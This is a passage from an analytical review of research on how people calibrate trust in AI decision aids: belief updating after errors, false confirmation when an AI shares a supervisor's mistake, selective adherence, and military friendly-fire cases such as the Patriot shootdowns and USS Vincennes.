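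Participants revised their beliefs in the right direction but only about half as far as the benchmark, so in this example they would end up at 67 per cent. The benchmark was based largely on their own predictions of how they would react, so they changed their minds less than they had said they would. Such slow learning preserves unfairly low opinions of a system as well as inflated ones. The one-half figure combines responses to errors and successes, so it does not show that people excused the errors.

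Beliefs about the AI also carried over between tasks. Someone whose belief was ten points higher at the end of one task began the next about three points higher. Biswas and colleagues consider this irrational because the tasks were unrelated. That standard seems too strict, because the same AI was used throughout and its performance on one task is some evidence of its general quality. Still, good results with pictures could lead people to trust its work on grammar too much.

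In a later analysis of the same data, *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) found that 67.3 per cent of stated beliefs did not change at all after feedback. Those that did change moved nearly as far as the benchmark on average, though leaving out the unchanged beliefs is bound to make the response look stronger. The typical participant therefore kept the same belief most of the time and occasionally made a full update, rather than making a partial one each time. Some may have changed their minds by amounts too small to bother reporting on a scale of 0 to 100. But the participants who never changed their stated belief in 30 trials finished about 30 points from the truth on average, compared with 21 for the rest, although the feedback they received was just as surprising.

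The reanalysis suggests, contrary to Leong and Zaki, that people tend not to excuse an AI's errors. When an error and a success were equally surprising, the error was slightly more likely to change the person's stated belief. The researchers also fitted 13 learning models to each person's answers in each task. One model, much like Leong and Zaki's, gave less weight to results that conflicted with the person's belief. It fitted best in only 32 of 656 cases, compared with 233 for a model in which beliefs never changed and 171 for one with separate learning rates for good and bad news. However, ten answers are too few to identify a model with much confidence. When the researchers simulated data from a known model, their method identified that model at most 60 per cent of the time, and only 4 per cent of the time for some models. The low count is therefore only weak evidence that people do not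 commonly excuse an AI's errors.

### When trust falls sharply

Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, found that people could learn quickly from an AI's mistakes. Their 200 participants watched an animation of coloured dots, then saw an AI's verdict on which colour was most common, along with its stated confidence. They then judged whether the verdict was correct. The colours were in fact equally common, so the confidence figure was the only clue. The AI was right half the time, and participants learned the outcome after every trial.

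A group working with an overconfident AI accepted 62 per cent of its wrong answers in the first ten of 50 trials but only 19 per cent in the last ten. Li and Steyvers estimated from these choices that participants' general trust in the AI changed more after an error (a learning rate of 0.46) than after a success (0.29). In a group with an underconfident AI, the rates were 0.14 after an error and 0.51 after a success. People seem to have learned most from the results that were most informative about the AI, which is the opposite of protecting a first impression.

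These conditions were very favourable for learning, with immediate feedback and an error every other trial. In another group, the AI was more likely to be wrong when its stated confidence was higher. In that group, 44 per cent of participants failed to learn the pattern, compared with fewer than 15 per cent in the other groups, so some people did keep their expectations despite plain evidence.

Biswas and colleagues summarise research on algorithm aversion as showing that a few visible errors can lower trust by more than Bayes' theorem would justify. They also cite an experiment in which one algorithm's poor performance made people less willing to use unrelated algorithms.

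People can also underestimate a system without any dramatic failure. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an AI gave two kinds of recommendation, which were right 73 and 80 per cent of the time. Participants' average estimates of these rates ranged from 58 to 71 per cent, depending on the kind of recommendation and what the researchers had told them. The students in Skitka's flight simulation likewise underestimated their aid.

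A sharp fall in trust after an error can be reasonable. The unbiased learner in the first example dropped from 0.80 to 0.65 after a single error because that learner had little evidence. If an estimate of 80 per cent has the weight of ten earlier results, one error should lower it to 73 per cent. If it has the weight of 100, one error should lower it to 79 per cent. A newcomer who loses a lot of trust after an error and a veteran who loses little after the same error may therefore both be right. To call the veteran biased, a researcher would need to know how much experience the veteran had and how much of it was in conditions like the present ones.

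### Which errors people excuse and which they punish

Gagnon-Bartsch and Bushong (2019) note that people may interpret a surprising outcome in line with their expectations or, conversely, contrast it with them, which makes a disappointing result seem worse than it was. No experiment described here varied the circumstances to see which response would follow, but differences between the experiments suggest some possibilities.

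The most obvious factor is whether people can find an excuse for the error. In Leong and Zaki's study, advisors predicted something partly random, and participants kept some faith in an advisor who did no better than chance. In Li and Steyvers's study, participants saw whether an answer was right or wrong, on a question that appeared to have a definite answer, and they adjusted quickly. Leong and Zaki expect people to find more excuses when feedback is late or complicated. It often is in military work, where investigators may take months and then blame the weather, the sensor and the crew as well as the software.

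The supervisor's confidence that an error occurred should matter too. If Pescetelli and Yeung are right, a supervisor who is certain that an aircraft is an airliner will lose some belief in a system that labels it hostile, while one who is unsure will not. Inexperienced supervisors would therefore be slow to notice that a system is poor, even if they have no particular faith in machines.

The system's stated confidence may work the same way. A confident claim that proves wrong is hard to blame on a difficult case, and in Li and Steyvers's experiment such errors were the clearest sign that the AI's stated confidence was too high.

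A supervisor is sometimes right to discount an error. If technicians trace a false label to a faulty antenna and replace the antenna, the error has little bearing on future labels. But a supervisor who discounts errors made in heavy clutter should also discount correct labels given on a clear day with one aircraft in the sky, at least when judging how the system will perform in a crowded strait. Excusing the errors while counting every easy success leads the supervisor to overestimate the system's reliability.

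Findings conflict on whether unexpected results change people's beliefs more than expected ones do. In Leong and Zaki's biased model, a person who estimates an advisor's accuracy at 0.80 changes that estimate slightly more after an expected success than after an unexpected error. In the data on the multipurpose AI, people were more likely to change their stated belief the further the result was from what they had expected. The type of advisor could explain the difference, since one was human and the other a machine. So could the task, since stock prices are noisy and grammar questions have known answers. An experimenter could separate these explanations by attributing the same predictions to a person or to a machine, on both kinds of task, and asking participants to estimate the advisor's accuracy after every result.

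## When the system agrees with what the supervisor already thinks

Supervisors who expect an attack may already believe that an approaching aircraft is hostile, whatever they think of the system. If the system then labels it hostile, they seem to have two reasons to believe so. If their expectation and the label are both wrong, comparing them will not reveal either error.

### Four combinations

Suppose a supervisor judges 1,000 aircraft before seeing the system's labels. The supervisor is right 80 per cent of the time and the system 95 per cent, and their errors are independent.

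| First judgment | System | Aircraft in 1,000 | Error that can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Agrees | 760 | None |
| Right | Disagrees | 40 | Supervisor gives up a right judgment |
| Wrong | Agrees | 10 | False confirmation |
| Wrong | Disagrees | 190 | Supervisor keeps a wrong judgment |

False confirmation occurs when a system makes the same mistake as its supervisor and so strengthens the supervisor's wrong judgment. If the supervisor instead gives up a correct judgment because the system disagrees, that is a commission error and may reflect automation bias. Sticking with a wrong judgment when the system disagrees may reflect algorithm aversion, or confirmation bias about the aircraft.

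In the 230 disagreements, the supervisor knows that either they or the system must be wrong. They have no such warning in the 770 agreements, so even a supervisor who picked the right side in every disagreement would still make the ten errors that the system shares.

The term "false confirmation" comes from Rosenbacke's study of physicians who used an AI to assess the risk of recurring ear infections. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig et al., 2024) reports that almost none of the physicians revised a wrong diagnosis that the AI had confirmed, and that these cases made up two thirds of all errors. But agreement gives a physician no new reason to reconsider. Measuring how many errors the AI's agreement caused would require knowing how many physicians would have corrected themselves without it.

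### Counting tumour cells

Pathologists estimate the percentage of tumour cells in a tissue sample because genetic tests can miss a mutation if there are too few. Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to do this for 20 images. Two weeks later, the experts repeated the task on the same images with a working AI model's predictions on the screen. The model was highly accurate on about half of the images and often badly wrong on the others.

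To study false confirmation, the researchers selected 216 final estimates that were wrong by more than five percentage points and for which the expert's first estimate and the AI's prediction had erred in the same direction. The final estimate lay about six points from the AI's prediction for every ten points between that prediction and the first estimate. Experts' final estimates were therefore closest to the AI's prediction when their first estimates had already been close to it. Rosbach and colleagues recognise that this does not establish bias. Someone who always moves 39 per cent of the way towards the AI's prediction would produce the same result.

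They therefore estimated how much weight experts gave to each source when their first estimate had been wrong.

| | AI within 15 points, and wrong in the same direction | AI more than 15 points away |
|---|---|---|
| Number of judgments | 78 | 139 |
| Weight on own first estimate | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| Weight on the AI | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Average confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.87 | 3.24 |

The researchers conclude that experts favoured advice that agreed with them. But they did not test whether the two weights on the AI differ, and the 0.17 gap between them is about as large as its standard error, so it could easily be chance. When the AI and the expert give nearly the same figure, it is also hard to determine statistically which one the final estimate followed.

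A separate reliance score was slightly higher for close advice, at 0.55 compared with 0.49. This score counts any change from the first estimate, even a change away from the AI's figure. An expert who ignores the AI and drifts from 40 to 35 per cent over two weeks scores 0.33 if the AI's figure is 45, but only 0.13 if it is 70. Ordinary inconsistency in an expert's estimates can therefore look like greater reliance on close advice.

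One would expect this difference in confidence if agreement reassures people even when it is wrong. However, the comparison does not subtract the confidence experts had expressed two weeks earlier, and the images on which they came close to the AI may have seemed easier to them from the start.

For half of the images, experts had a ten-second countdown. The researchers expected time pressure to strengthen confirmation bias, but experts ended up closer to the AI's prediction, at 5.6 points away for every ten points of initial difference, compared with 6.5 without the countdown. The researchers interpret this as weaker confirmation bias, and suggest that automation bias may take over when time is short. However, they did not repeat the comparison of weights under time pressure, so the result does not show that hurried experts favoured agreeing advice any less.

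### Right judgments overturned

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) appears to report the same experiment, since the sample and procedure match. It counts how often the AI's wrong predictions overturned experts' right judgments. An estimate of the share of tumour cells counted as right if it fell on the same side of 25 per cent as the true share, because one kind of DNA sequencing requires at least 25 per cent. In 560 judgments with the AI, experts switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one 38 times, and from a wrong answer to the AI's right one 29 times.

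The researchers divide 38 by 560 and report an automation bias rate of 7 per cent. But experts could make this error only when they had been right and the AI was wrong. If there were 100 such cases, the rate among them would be 38 per cent. The AI may not have caused all 38 switches, though. An expert who estimates 26 per cent one week may estimate 24 two weeks later, and no group repeated the task without the AI, so the researchers could not measure how often this happens.

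Harmful switches outnumbered helpful ones, yet the AI made the estimates more accurate on average. The typical error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. Whether the AI helped therefore depends partly on whether a hospital needs an accurate percentage or a correct judgment of which side of a threshold it falls on.

Time pressure did not change the number of harmful switches, which was 19 with the countdown and 19 without. The average error in those cases was larger with the countdown (27.8 points, compared with 19.4), but the errors varied so much that the difference could be due to chance.

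Across all 560 judgments, experts gave their own first estimate a weight of 0.55 and the AI's prediction a weight of 0.44. Rosbach and colleagues describe this as anchoring, but two equally accurate sources deserve roughly equal weight, and their paper cites a view that moving halfway towards independent advice is rational. The AI also influenced experts when its prediction was further from the truth than their own first estimate, which is better evidence of anchoring. It influenced them less in those cases, so they seem to have partly recognised poor advice.

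Researchers have to count overturned judgments and false confirmations separately. A count of switches misses every false confirmation, because the expert's wrong judgment doesn't change. A count of final errors includes false confirmations, but mixes them with overturned judgments and with errors that experts made against the AI's advice. Distrusting the AI may prevent an overturned judgment, but when the expert and the AI are both wrong, it only returns the expert to the same wrong judgment.

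### A machine that approves a mistake

Kim, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Trust and Performance in Human-Automation Interaction*, give the example of a pharmacist who puts the wrong drug in a bottle. An AI scans the bottle as a safety check, mistakes its contents for the prescribed drug, and wrongly confirms to the pharmacist that the bottle is right.

In an experiment on this kind of error, 35 students worked through 60 puzzles. Each puzzle showed a three-dimensional object and five pictures, one of which showed the same object rotated. After a student chose a picture, an AI displayed the object it had supposedly recognised in that picture. The student then pressed "I was right" or "I was wrong", learned the answer and rated their trust in the AI.

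The researchers compared two situations in which both the student's first choice and the AI's recognition were wrong.

| | AI displayed some other object | AI displayed the object the student was looking for |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final decisions | 62.7% | 24.2% |
| Time to decide | 4.8 seconds | 3.3 seconds |
| Average change in trust | −0.8 | −7.0 |

Students were much worse at catching their mistakes when the AI agreed with them, but this comparison exaggerates the harm of false confirmation. When the AI displayed a different object, its answer was also wrong, but it still correctly indicated that the student's choice was wrong. The 62.7 per cent therefore partly reflects help from the AI, and the experiment had no condition in which students reconsidered without it.

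Accepting the AI's approval was also reasonable. The AI was designed to display the desired object for 80 per cent of right choices and 10 per cent of wrong ones, so its approval multiplied the odds that a choice was right by eight. Even for a student who had guessed blindly among the five pictures, approval raised the odds of being right from 1:4 to 2:1. Students who knew these rates and followed the Bayesian benchmark would have accepted every approval, and so got every falsely confirmed case wrong.

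Students behaved less reasonably when the AI displayed a different object from the one they had chosen. It did this for 20 per cent of right choices and 90 per cent of wrong ones, so students should have kept their choice only if they were more than about 82 per cent sure of it. Their average confidence in these cases was only 43 on a scale of 0 to 100, yet they kept the wrong answer more than a third of the time. They may have been protecting their first choice, but they also had to learn the AI's error rates as they went along.

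Kim and colleagues attribute the larger fall in trust to outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by how well it turned out. On this view, students lost more trust in the AI after errors that had worse results for them. But the students needed the AI to tell them whether their choices were right, and it failed to do so only when it gave a false approval, so they had good reason to lose more trust after those errors. They could respond this way because they saw the correct answer every time. A supervisor who never learns what the aircraft was will count a false confirmation as another case in which the system was right.

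### How much confidence agreement deserves

Agreement is evidence for a judgment to the extent that the system would have disagreed had the judgment been wrong. In the example of 1,000 aircraft, the system disagrees with 190 of the supervisor's 200 wrong judgments, so its agreement means a great deal. If the two share a source of error, it means less, as with an observation from the system's own radar. With two possible answers, the probability that they are right when they agree is

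(1 − h − s + j) / (1 − h − s + 2j)

where h is the supervisor's error rate, s is the system's error rate, and j is how often both are wrong about the same aircraft. For a supervisor who is right 80 per cent of the time and a system that is right 95 per cent of the time, this gives:

| Aircraft in 1,000 that both get wrong | Wrong judgments the system disputes | Probability of being right when they agree |
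|---|---|---|
| 10 (independent errors) | 190 of 200 | 0.987 |
| 30 | 170 of 200 | 0.963 |
| 50 (supervisor shares all the system's errors) | 150 of 200 | 0.941 |

In every row, agreement justifies more confidence than the supervisor's original 0.80. In the last row, however, a label the supervisor agrees with is slightly less likely to be right than the system's labels overall (0.95), because all the system's errors are among the agreements. In the middle row, a supervisor who wrongly assumes that their own errors are independent of the system's will expect 13 errors in every 1,000 agreements, but the actual number is 37.

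A supervisor and a system can make the same error because they rely on the same radar, or because the warning that made the supervisor suspicious also led technicians to raise the system's threat settings. Developers can also build shared errors into a system by training it on human decisions. For example, a hiring algorithm trained on a company's past choices can learn its recruiters' prejudices and then appear to confirm them.

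People may even prefer systems that agree with them. Rosbach and colleagues summarise an experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues in which people agreed more with an AI that made humanlike errors than with an equally accurate AI that made different ones. Some of this agreement would occur even if people ignored the AI, because those who make the same mistakes agree more often. But the AI with unfamiliar errors would be the better check on a human supervisor.

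People can become more confident without changing their answer. *The Bad Thing About Good Advice* reports experiments in which people barely changed their estimates but became significantly more confident when a good advisor's advice largely agreed with their first opinion. People deciding whether to fire at a target also become more confident when a robot agrees with them. Some increase is warranted, because independent agreement is a sign that the first opinion was right. But people are typically overconfident to begin with, and agreeing advice can make this worse. The radiologists studied by Agarwal and colleagues seem to have made a related mistake by treating the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading of the same X-ray.

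### Following advice that fits a belief

Selective adherence means following a system's advice mainly when it matches what the supervisor already believes. Some of it is rational. If a supervisor is right 80 per cent of the time and the system 70 per cent, and their errors are independent and equally serious, the supervisor should trust their own judgment whenever the two disagree. This supervisor will follow the system only when it agrees with them, but they aren't giving its advice too little weight. To show bias, researchers need to test a belief that shouldn't affect the decision, such as an ethnic stereotype.

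Alon-Barkat and Busuioc showed participants a prediction of a teacher's performance that other evidence contradicted, and told them it came from either an algorithm or a human expert. Participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert, so the researchers found no automation bias. In a further experiment, the researchers varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert.

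When Alon-Barkat and Busuioc repeated the experiment with Dutch civil servants, they did not find selective adherence. The experiment came shortly after a scandal over an algorithm that the Dutch tax authority had used in wrongly accusing families, many from immigrant backgrounds, of childcare-benefit fraud. The researchers suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but they had no results from officials before the scandal for comparison.

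Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach looked for the same effect in hiring in *Michael is better than Mehmet* (2024). They asked 260 people, nearly all raised in Germany or Austria, to review an algorithm's scores of eight applicants for each of two jobs. Participants could change any score. For half of them, the algorithm scored applicants with Turkish names and photographs about ten points lower than equally qualified German applicants.

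In that group, 54 of 130 people (about 42 per cent) later reported a bias in favour of Germans when asked directly. So did 15 of the 130 whose algorithm was unbiased, which suggests that some people would have reported discrimination in any case. On average, participants with the biased algorithm raised the Turkish applicants' scores by about two points more than the other group did, and lowered the scores of the Germans paired with them by about two points more, which removed less than half of the unfair gap.

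The evidence that prejudice affected these corrections is weak. The researchers correlated three measures of attitudes to Turkish people with the total size of participants' changes for each job. Only one of the six correlations was significant, at −0.16. If the six tests were independent and prejudice had no effect, at least one would still be significant about a quarter of the time. The total also counts changes in either direction and to any applicant, so a participant who lowered the Turkish applicants' scores further would appear to rely less on the biased algorithm.

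People with more negative feelings towards Turkish people were also less likely to report a bias (a correlation of 0.18 between negative feelings and not noticing). Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach interpret this as people failing to notice discrimination that matched their views. But the analysis seems to include all 260 participants, and those with the unbiased algorithm were right to report nothing. A more direct test would be whether, among people with the biased algorithm, the more prejudiced restored fewer of the points it had taken from Turkish applicants.

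Experts may also be selective about advice. Rosbach and colleagues describe research by Bashkirova and Krpan in which psychologists were more willing to accept an AI's recommendations that matched their own judgment. Those who rated their expertise highly were more sceptical of recommendations that did not match. This could be bias, or psychologists with better judgment could be giving that judgment more weight. Self-ratings are not enough to tell which, because some of the psychologists may have overestimated their skill.

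### Which belief the supervisor protects

Confirmation bias can make a supervisor rely on a system more or less. Supervisors who are protecting the belief that the system is accurate rely on it more. If they are protecting a belief about an aircraft, they rely more on output that agrees with that belief and less on output that doesn't. For example, the crew of the USS Vincennes, who shot down an airliner in 1988, acted against data from their own system that showed the aircraft climbing.

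A supervisor may trust the system and also suspect an attack, and these beliefs conflict when the system labels the suspected attacker civilian. The pathology experiment suggests that time pressure makes people more likely to side with the system in such cases, though its experts were estimating percentages and had no reason to fear an attack.

Researchers who measure only how often a supervisor follows the system can mistake confirmation bias for too much or too little trust in the system. A supervisor who expects an attack will seem too trusting when the system wrongly labels airliners hostile, and too distrustful when it correctly labels them civil.

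## Evidence from military experiments and operations

Most participants in the experiments so far were students, doctors or online workers, and none had to decide whether to kill anyone. Two recent studies are closer to the work of air-defence operators because they asked people to tell enemies from friends with a machine's help. Inquiries into real shootdowns and air strikes provide more direct evidence, but they have no comparison group because investigators start from a disaster.

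### A robot that disagreed at random

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) put people in charge of an imaginary armed drone. The researchers first showed participants pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike, and told them that sparing enemies would also lead to civilian deaths. In each of 12 trials, participants then saw eight aerial photographs of buildings for 0.65 seconds each, marked with a tick for enemies or a tilde for civilians. One photograph reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall the symbol and rate their confidence from 0 to 100. After a robot agreed or disagreed with them, they answered again and chose whether to fire a missile.

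The robot introduced itself as a fallible partner that would give an independent opinion, but it could not process images, and it disagreed in half the trials, whether or not the participant was right. Participants never learned during the task which answers were correct.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 undergraduates | 423 people in the US, online |
| Reversed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
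| Reversed their decision about firing when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Kept their identification when the robot agreed | 98.8% | 97.8% |
| Accuracy before the robot's opinion | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Final accuracy when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The robot's appearance made little difference. In the first experiment, a life-sized robot in the room had no more influence than a projection of it. In the second, participants reversed 67.9 per cent of their identifications when a humanoid disagreed, 68.9 per cent when a talking machine with cameras did, and 65.1 per cent when the same machine disagreed only through displayed text.

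The fall in accuracy was partly due to the design. Because the robot disagreed at random, its disagreements were right only as often as participants had been wrong, which was 28 per cent of the time in the first experiment. An independent system with an accuracy of 70 per cent would have been right in 48 per cent of its disagreements with the same people. Accuracy also barely fell in the trials where the robot agreed, so the fall across all trials was smaller, from 72 to about 63 per cent in the first experiment and from 65 to about 53 per cent in the second.

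Participants still gave some weight to their own memories. In the first experiment, those who kept their answer when the robot disagreed had started with an average confidence of 66, compared with 49 for those who changed it. The averages from that experiment imply that participants gave up about 53 per cent of their right answers and 72 per cent of their wrong ones. Holbrook and colleagues report the same tendency in the second experiment, but the averages there imply the reverse (about 70 per cent of right answers and 62 per cent of wrong ones), unless participants happened to be unusually accurate in the trials where the robot disagreed.

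### Whether the reversals were unreasonable

Participants had good reason to expect the robot to do well, although Holbrook and colleagues describe them as "dramatically disposed to overtrust" unreliable AI. Remembering which of two symbols appeared on a picture, after seeing eight pictures in five seconds, is much harder for a person than for a computer with a camera. In the second experiment, participants rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85. If someone is right 72 per cent of the time and thinks that a robot judging independently is right 90 per cent of the time, they should expect the robot to be right in 78 per cent of disagreements.

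Holbrook and colleagues suggest that participants might have inferred from the many disagreements that the robot was faulty, but 12 trials provide little evidence of that. A robot with 90 per cent accuracy would disagree with a person who is right 72 per cent of the time in about four trials out of 12, and this one disagreed in six. Six disagreements are only about 2.2 times as likely from a robot that answers at random as from one that is 90 per cent accurate, so a participant who started out 9 to 1 in favour of the accurate robot should still have favoured it by about 4 to 1 at the end. Participants had to make most of their decisions before they had seen all of this evidence. Those who underestimated their own memory had even less reason for suspicion, since they would have blamed themselves for the disagreements.

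The experiment therefore does not establish that reversing was biased when judged against the Bayesian benchmark. It does show that people readily credit a machine with high accuracy without seeing any record of its performance. It is evidence about belief in the system and adoption of its output, the first two links in the chain from belief to error.

Participants who rated the robot as more intelligent reversed their decisions more often when it disagreed, and gained more confidence when it agreed. This fits the idea that believing a system is accurate makes people rely on it more. However, participants rated the robot after the last trial, so some may have called it intelligent because they had followed it.

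Participants were more likely to change an identification from enemy to civilian than from civilian to enemy. Holbrook and colleagues interpret this as reluctance to kill, even in a simulation, and suggest that unreliable advice to hold fire may sway people more than unreliable advice to shoot. In the first experiment, participants who reversed were no more confident afterwards (48) than before (49), so many of them acted on the robot's opinion without being convinced by it.

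These findings do not directly show how people treat contrary evidence that they can check. The symbol had vanished, so participants' only evidence against the robot was a fading memory. Holbrook and colleagues also stress that the task does not resemble real military procedures and call for studies with soldiers and police.

### Cadets and civilians

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports an experiment conducted in May 2025 with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. The cadets classified aircraft as friendly or enemy by the taper of the wings and the shape of the wing tips and tail. They first did five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit. They then did ten rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had seven or ten seconds to answer.

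After each first answer, participants in eight of the nine conditions received advice from what the researchers described as either an AI or a human analyst. The researchers said this adviser had either "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested, and they made its advice right or wrong at random. Participants could then change their answer.

Kahn and colleagues compared their results with those of an identical experiment that Horowitz and Kahn had run in 2022 with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. In the earlier experiment, people with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to it, people with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this overreliance levelled off among the most experienced. For their comparison, Kahn and colleagues selected the 702 participants who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

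| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in practice rounds | 52% | 77% |
| Changed their answer after advice, all rounds | 23% | 14% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, easier rounds | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) | 3.9% (20 of 516) |
| Rejected right AI advice, easier rounds | 45.1% (718 of 1,592) | 44.4% (229 of 516) |

The second row comes from the summary statistics and counts any change of answer in rounds with advice. Elsewhere, Kahn and colleagues give switching rates of 11.6 per cent for the public and 6.5 per cent for cadets, but do not explain why these differ from the summary statistics. In both sets of figures, cadets changed their answers roughly 60 per cent as often as the public did.

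Kahn and colleagues conclude that cadets are less prone to automation bias than the public but just as prone to algorithm aversion. The figures on aversion do not support that comparison. The researchers intended to count only cases where the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but the totals are too large. The 236 cadets each played five easier rounds, and four of the nine conditions included AI advice, so about 524 rounds should have had AI advice of any kind. The reported total for cadets is 516. The same calculation for the public gives 1,560, close to the reported 1,592. The 229 "rejections" by cadets therefore seem to include every round in which the AI was right and the cadet did not switch. Many of those cadets must already have been right, so they had no reason to switch.

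The same problem makes the rates for wrong advice too low, because they include rounds in which the AI was right. In a separate analysis limited to wrong advice, the researchers estimate that the public followed it 18.2 per cent of the time and cadets 8.3 per cent. The true gap may be wider, because only people who start with the right answer can give it up for wrong advice, and cadets probably started with it more often.

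Their skill could also explain the gap without any bias. There were two possible answers, so the public's practice accuracy of 52 per cent was about what guessing would produce. Someone who is guessing has more reason to follow advice than someone who is right 77 per cent of the time, so the public would have followed more of the wrong advice even if both groups had weighed the advice perfectly.

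Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice accuracy, and the difference between the groups remained. But each person's practice score came from only five rounds. If everyone had guessed, the scores would have had a standard deviation of about 22 percentage points, and the public's scores had a standard deviation of 25. The practice scores were mostly noise, so adjusting for them cannot have removed much of the effect of skill.

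The surveys were also three years apart. ChatGPT appeared between them, in late 2022, and the cadets reported much more experience with AI than the public did. The two groups also differed in nationality and sex. The 702 members of the public came from nine countries, and 57 per cent of the public were women, compared with 28 per cent of the cadets. Any of these factors could have contributed, and the researchers acknowledge that they cannot show that West Point's training caused the difference.

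The cadets' response to the description of the adviser is better evidence of good judgment. By the smaller switching measure, they switched 8.5 per cent of the time when the adviser had supposedly been tested extensively and 4.6 per cent when it had not. The public switched about equally often in both cases. The description was worthless because both kinds of adviser were right at random, but participants could not know that. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made no significant difference to the cadets. Consistent with this, more of them disagreed than agreed that AI is on balance more accurate than people, while the public leaned towards agreeing.

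In both studies, people formed a judgment before they received the machine's output. In real operations, a crew usually sees the machine's label before forming a judgment, often after weeks of being told what to expect.

### Patriot batteries in 2003

The US Army's Patriot system detects aircraft and missiles, classifies them, and can fire at them with little human help. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March, a battery destroyed a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. On 2 April, another destroyed a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot.

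A UK Ministry of Defence board of inquiry found that the software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The battery queried the aircraft's transponder and got no reply, probably because the transponder had failed. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide, and fired in what they believed was self-defence. The board also found that the software's criteria for such missiles were too broad for the threat in Iraq, and that the crew's training had focused on generic threats and neglected false alarms.

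The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot operators were "trained to trust the system's software". The Army had adopted a largely automatic procedure because it expected heavy missile attacks, in which people would be too slow. But in the Iraq war, by the panel's count, Patriot batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties.

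Those numbers affect how much operators should trust a label. Suppose the software recognises every missile and mistakes one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile. If all 41,000 flights had passed within range, it would have produced about four false missile labels alongside the nine true ones, so almost a third of its missile labels would have been wrong. Operators who knew how rarely the software misidentified aircraft could still have trusted its missile labels far too much.

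The Patriot shootdowns are the clearest operational example of misplaced trust in a system. It is harder to say that the crew that shot down the Tornado was biased, because the one cross-check it had time for seemed to support the system's label. Its situation is fairly close to one that Kahn and colleagues describe, in which standard procedures call for personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. They place the fault in such cases with senior commanders, not with an individual's automation bias.

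The battery crew may not have decided to fire on the F/A-18. According to *Army of None* (2018) by Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes about autonomous weapons, operators saw what looked like a ballistic missile, and a commander ordered the launchers made ready. The battery was set to fire automatically, so it fired once they were ready. On this account, the operators misjudged both what the system had detected and what it would do next.

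### A ship that expected its equipment to work

In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea and fired at another. Both crew members of the first aircraft ejected and survived. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), the Navy's inquiry partly blamed "expectation and false belief" that Link 16 (a network through which friendly units share their positions) and the equipment for identifying friend or foe were working properly.

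Link 16 had been down for about three hours that evening. The ship's console showed the two returning jets as "unknown" instead of "friendly", and people aboard believed that every friendly aircraft had already landed. They were also expecting attacks by Houthi drones and missiles.

A crew that wrongly believes its identification equipment is working will misinterpret the absence of a reply from an aircraft. Suppose that working equipment gets a reply from 98 per cent of friendly aircraft and from no hostile ones. The absence of a reply then multiplies the odds that an aircraft is hostile by 50. If the equipment is down, it gets no reply from either friendly or hostile aircraft, so the absence of a reply should not change the odds. A crew that doesn't know about the fault can therefore fire on its own side even if the rest of its reasoning is correct.

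This is the only one of these incidents in which investigators explicitly named a false belief about a system's condition as a cause. That belief combined with a belief about the specific case, that no friendly aircraft remained in the air. Either belief alone would have made an unidentified aircraft look threatening, so the outcome doesn't show how much each contributed.

### USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats, and its crew had heard that Iran had moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, the airport the airliner had just left.

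Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the official investigation, compared the crew's statements with data recorded by Aegis, the ship's combat system. The recordings showed the aircraft climbing throughout and transmitting a civil code. Crew members had reported it as descending towards the ship, and one had reported a military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. Fogarty thought this code might have come from a different aircraft, still on the ground at Bandar Abbas. He concluded that, after the report of the military code, the sailor coordinating tactical information had distorted the data in "an unconscious attempt to make available evidence fit a preconceived scenario".

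That describes confirmation bias in favor of a hypothesis that people had formed. Commentators have nevertheless used the incident to illustrate opposite attitudes to machines. Kahn and colleagues cite it as a case of algorithm aversion, in which the crew rejected Aegis's correct identification of a civilian airliner. P. W. Singer, in *Wired for War* (2009), presents it as a case of deference, in which nobody in the command crew was willing to challenge a computer that made the aircraft look like a fighter.

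Fogarty's findings fit neither version well. Aegis recorded the altitude and the code correctly but did not identify the aircraft as an airliner. The crew assigned the identity, and the display then showed the symbol for an aircraft assumed to be hostile. Someone across the room who saw that symbol could easily have mistaken a colleague's guess for the system's output. If so, both commentators are partly right, since some of the crew would have been deferring to a display while the underlying data contradicted what they believed.

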